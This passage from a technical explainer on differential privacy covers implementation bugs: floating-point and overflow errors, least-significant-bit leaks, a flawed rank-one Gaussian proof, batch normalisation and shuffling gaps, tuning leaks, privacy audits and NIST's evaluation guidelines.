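The experiments are also weak evidence for mixing. The mixture scored 0.85 on the F1 measure of accuracy, compared with 0.76 for Gaussian noise at ε = 0.8 and 0.71 for Laplace noise at ε = 0.7. According to the paper's formulas, the mixture contains more Gaussian noise than the Gaussian run and more Laplace noise than the Laplace run. More noise rarely makes a model more accurate, so something else probably differed between the runs.

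### Sums that computers get wrong

A correct formula for sensitivity may not hold for the program that computes the sum, because computers add numbers with limited precision. Casacuberta and colleagues found that essentially all differential privacy libraries scaled their noise as if the arithmetic were exact.

Integers can overflow. An 8-bit integer runs from 0 to 255, and 255 + 1 gives 0, so one extra person can change a count by 255. Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so adding a small number to a large one may change nothing. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, adding 256 ones and then 128 twos gives 512. Adding the twos first gives 256, and the total stays there because each 1 added afterward is lost to rounding. Reordering the records therefore changes the sum by 256, although its sensitivity should be at most 2.

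Rounding can also magnify the effect of a tiny change. Casacuberta and colleagues construct lists of n nearly equal numbers in which replacing one entry changes the total by n − 1 times the intended sensitivity. For a list of 1,025 numbers in 32-bit format, noise scaled to the intended sensitivity would be 1,024 times too small.

Casacuberta and colleagues' attacks worked on libraries from Google, IBM and the OpenDP project. In one test at a nominal ε of 0.5, they identified which of two neighbouring datasets a library had used in all but 3 of 20,000 runs. With a correct mechanism, they would have made at least about 7,500 errors. The datasets were contrived, but an analyst who can write custom queries could turn real records into such a dataset. They expect the same attack to work on DP-SGD if the attacker can choose the loss function, though they did not test this.

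One repair is to add integers instead. The program divides each value by a small step size, rounds it to an integer, sums the results with protection against overflow, and adds integer noise. It then multiplies the noisy sum by the step size. This multiplication is post-processing, so its rounding errors do not weaken the privacy guarantee. For clipped gradients, the program should round each coordinate towards zero, because rounding to the nearest integer can raise the norm above the clipping threshold.

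### Noise that reveals the true value

The proof for the Laplace mechanism assumes that the noise can be any real number. Programs usually draw a random number U between 0 and 1, compute b·ln(U) and choose a random sign. With limited precision, several values of U can give the same result, and some results never occur. If the impossible outputs differ between two neighbouring datasets, a single output can rule out one of the datasets.

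On a computer that keeps three significant digits, the output can reveal whether the true value was 0 or 1, even after noise is added. If the true value is 0, noise of 0.0523 produces the output 0.0523. If it is 1, the noise has to be about −0.948 for a similar output. Noise of that size has only three decimals, so the sum can be 0.052 or 0.053 but never 0.0523. A fourth decimal in the output therefore proves that the true value was 0. Tumult's *Tiny bits matter* describes the same flaw in real 64-bit arithmetic, where adding noise to 1 always gives a multiple of 2⁻⁵³, but adding noise to 0 may not.

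Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, discovered the problem. When the true value was either 0 or 1, a single output revealed which at least 35% of the time at every noise scale he plotted, up to 3. Even at a scale of one million, which should give ε = 10⁻⁶, one output ruled out one of two neighbouring databases almost 40% of the time. Mironov used this to reconstruct an 18,000-record database protected by PINQ, an early privacy system, with fewer than 1,000 queries and a total nominal ε below 10⁻⁶. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, extended the attack to Gaussian noise, including in privately trained deep learning models.

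Rounding only the noise can make matters worse. If the noise is always a multiple of 0.01 and the two possible true values are 0 and 0.005, the third decimal of the output reveals which is the true value. Gradients would be especially exposed because they can take almost any value.

Mironov's snapping mechanism rounds after the addition. It limits the true value to the range from −B to B, adds carefully computed Laplace noise of scale λ, and rounds the sum to a multiple of the smallest power of two that is at least λ. It then limits the result to the same range. For a function with sensitivity 1, this satisfies pure differential privacy with

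ε = 1/λ + 2⁻⁴⁹·B/λ.

With λ = 10 and B = 1,000, the second term is about 2 × 10⁻¹³. But the answer is coarser, since every output between the limits is a multiple of 16.

Whole-number noise avoids this rounding. The discrete Laplace distribution gives each integer k the probability

Pr[Z = k] = (1 − e^(−1/b)) / (1 + e^(−1/b)) · e^(−|k|/b).

Discrete Laplace noise added to an integer sum has the same guarantee as ordinary Laplace noise, by the same triangle-inequality proof. It also needs a careful implementation. Jin and colleagues showed that the time a program takes to draw the noise can reveal its size.

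Another repair keeps floating-point outputs. The program calculates a range that must contain the exact noisy value, and narrows it until every number in the range rounds to the same output. The output is therefore the exact noisy value after rounding, which is post-processing. Slides from a 2023 USENIX talk by Damien Desfontaines list OpenDP as fixed. IBM's Diffprivlib offered the snapping mechanism for Laplace noise but had no fix for other distributions.

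### The rank-one Gaussian mechanism

Even correct code does not provide the guarantee if the proof is wrong. The length of ordinary Gaussian noise grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. In 2024 Ji and Li proposed picking one random direction and moving along it by a normally distributed amount, so that the length hardly depends on the number of coordinates. For 128 coordinates, sensitivity 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, their theorem requires noise with an average squared length of 2.5, while ordinary Gaussian noise needs about 1,780 for the same guarantee.

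Wei and colleagues found the error. The privacy loss compares two densities at the same output o, so the noise must be o − f(D) on one dataset and o − f(D′) on the other. These two vectors differ by exactly f(D′) − f(D), but the faulty proof treats their directions as independent random draws, which would be nearly perpendicular in 128 dimensions. Instead, the noise on D is nearly perpendicular to the difference f(D) − f(D′).

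A short calculation shows how much this matters. If s is the average squared length, the density of the noise at distance r from the true value is proportional to

r^(−(d−1)) · exp(−r²/(2s)).

Take an output on D for which the noise has a squared length of 2.5. Because the shift of length 1 is almost perpendicular to the noise, the squared distance from f(D′) is about 3.5. The privacy loss is then

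(127/2)·ln(3.5/2.5) + 1/(2 × 2.5) ≈ 21.6,

although the theorem promises a loss of at most 1 almost always. Wei and colleagues calculated that the true δ at ε = 1 is 0.98. For values of ε from 0.1 to 8, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.9998, against the promised 0.00001.

Evaluating the privacy loss at a typical output is a quick test for any new kind of noise. The test can refute a theorem but can't confirm one, because a rare output may still have a large loss. Finding subtler mistakes, such as the one in Lap2's accounting for random batches, requires checking the full bound.

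### Data that the accounting leaves out

Clipping relies on each person's record affecting only that person's gradient. Batch normalisation, a common layer in image models, violates this condition because it rescales each example with the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch. Suppose a batch of three patients has the values 1, 2 and 3 at some point in the network. Batch normalisation turns the first patient's value into −1.22. If only the third patient's value changed, from 3 to 9, the first patient's normalised value would become −0.84.

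Removing one person can therefore change every other gradient in the batch. In a batch of 1,000, the clipped sum could change by up to C + 999 × 2C = 1,999C, but the noise is calibrated for a change of at most C. Barczewski and Ramon (2023), in *DP-SGD with weight clipping*, recommend group normalisation, which computes its averages separately for each example.

Tuning is easier to overlook because it happens outside the training loop. A trainer may try 20 learning rates, compare the models on private data and publish the best one. Randomised response shows how much privacy this kind of selection can lose. At ε = 1, a report is wrong 26.9% of the time. If someone generates 20 reports and publishes one that matches the true answer whenever possible, the published report is wrong only if all 20 are wrong. The probability of that is 4 × 10⁻¹², so the privacy loss rises from 1 to 26.

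Real tuning uses a cruder comparison and usually leaks far less, but the ε of the selected run does not account for that leak. Lowy and colleagues acknowledged that their ε did not account for tuning the mixing weights in their experiments with public data. A trainer can tune on public data instead, or add up the ε values of all the runs and make the final choice with a private selection step.

Shuffling causes a third gap. The accounting for random batches assumes that each record enters each batch independently. Many programs instead shuffle the data and split it into batches, so every record appears exactly once per pass.

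If each batch includes each record independently with probability 1%, a record misses all 100 batches of a pass with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. An output that shows no trace of a person is therefore at least 0.37 times as likely with the person in the dataset as without, however small the noise is. This limits the privacy loss from such an output to about 1. Shuffling removes the limit because it places every record in one of the batches.

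The earlier example with 100,000 records and 1,000 steps gave ε = 0.18 at δ = 10⁻⁶ for independently drawn batches. If the program shuffles the data instead, and removing a person leaves an empty place in their batch, each pass through the data has a privacy loss of at most 0.1. The run makes ten passes, so basic composition gives ε = 1.0. The true value may be lower, but the published 0.18 would be unproven. The trainer can either report the weaker bound or draw the batches independently, as Barczewski and Ramon's algorithm does.

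### How an audit finds a bug

Audits like those of label privacy can also expose bugs. Here the attacker guesses whether a certain example was in the training data. Let TPR be the true positive rate, the share of models trained with the example for which the attacker says "yes", and let FPR be the false positive rate, the same share for models trained without it. Approximate differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε·FPR + δ, so

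ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR ).

If this lower bound exceeds the proved ε, the proof or the code is wrong.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested Backpropagation Clipping, a training method whose published code reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with a claimed ε of 0.21 and δ of 10⁻⁵. They trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus one mislabelled image. They guessed that a model had been trained with the image whenever its loss on that image was below 2.64. This guess was right for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and wrong for 174 of those trained without it. With 174 wrong guesses, the claimed guarantee would allow only about 216 right ones.

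Luck can distort such counts, so the audit uses cautious limits for both rates. The true positive rate was almost certainly above 4.491%, and the false positive rate below 0.274%. The bound is therefore

ε ≥ ln( (0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274 ) ≈ 2.79,

more than ten times the claimed value. Tramèr and colleagues chose the image and the threshold using separate models, since reusing the same ones would have biased the result. They estimate that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

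The cause was a division in the wrong place. The loss function averaged over the batch of 4,096 examples, so each example's signal had already been divided by 4,096 before clipping. The code then clipped the signal to the full threshold but also divided the sensitivity by 4,096, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. A simple check would have caught the error. If one example can contribute at most s, the gradient of a batch of B examples cannot be longer than B·s, and the code violated this limit. Correcting the noise made the model much less accurate.

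The size of this bug suggests that 2.79 may be far below the true ε. Training thousands of large models is too expensive, so in newer audits the auditor plants many examples in a single run and guesses which ones the training used. Experiments in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) suggest that for some algorithms these audits never reach the true ε, however many examples they use.

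Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, test a program by examining its intermediate steps. Their tool runs the program on one dataset and records the output of every noisy step. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers, replacing the output of each noisy step with the recorded one. Everything computed after the noise should be identical in both runs, and any difference shows that private data have leaked into a later step. The tool also measures how much the input to each noisy step differs between the runs and compares this with the sensitivity declared in the program.

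Two runs on a suitable pair of datasets could expose batch normalisation or a misplaced division without an attack. The tool found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries, including Opacus, SmartNoise SDK and Diffprivlib. It can miss bugs that the chosen datasets do not trigger.

### What NIST tells evaluators to check

In March 2025 NIST published the final version of SP 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). It arranges the points to check in a pyramid and describes "privacy hazards", the common mistakes in turning the mathematics into a working system. According to NIST slides on the draft, an evaluator has to consider every aspect of a guarantee together. The first hazard they list is the choice and interpretation of ε, with ε ≤ 1 as the traditional rule of thumb. The second is faulty code. Bugs are easy to introduce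 and hard to detect, so the slides recommend well-tested libraries.

Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a vendor's summary, says that the guidelines prefer guarantees that protect everything a user contributed over guarantees for single records, and that the guidelines also warn about floating-point errors and leaks through timing.

An evaluator of a privately trained model should therefore ask for the protected unit, ε and δ, the clipping rule, how the program draws its batches, and a list of every other computation that used the private data. Using a well-tested library is sound advice but not sufficient. Casacuberta and colleagues broke the privacy guarantee of Google's library, and years later Cebere and colleagues found violations in widely used packages. An evaluator should also ask which version of the library the trainer used and what tests the complete training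 program has passed.
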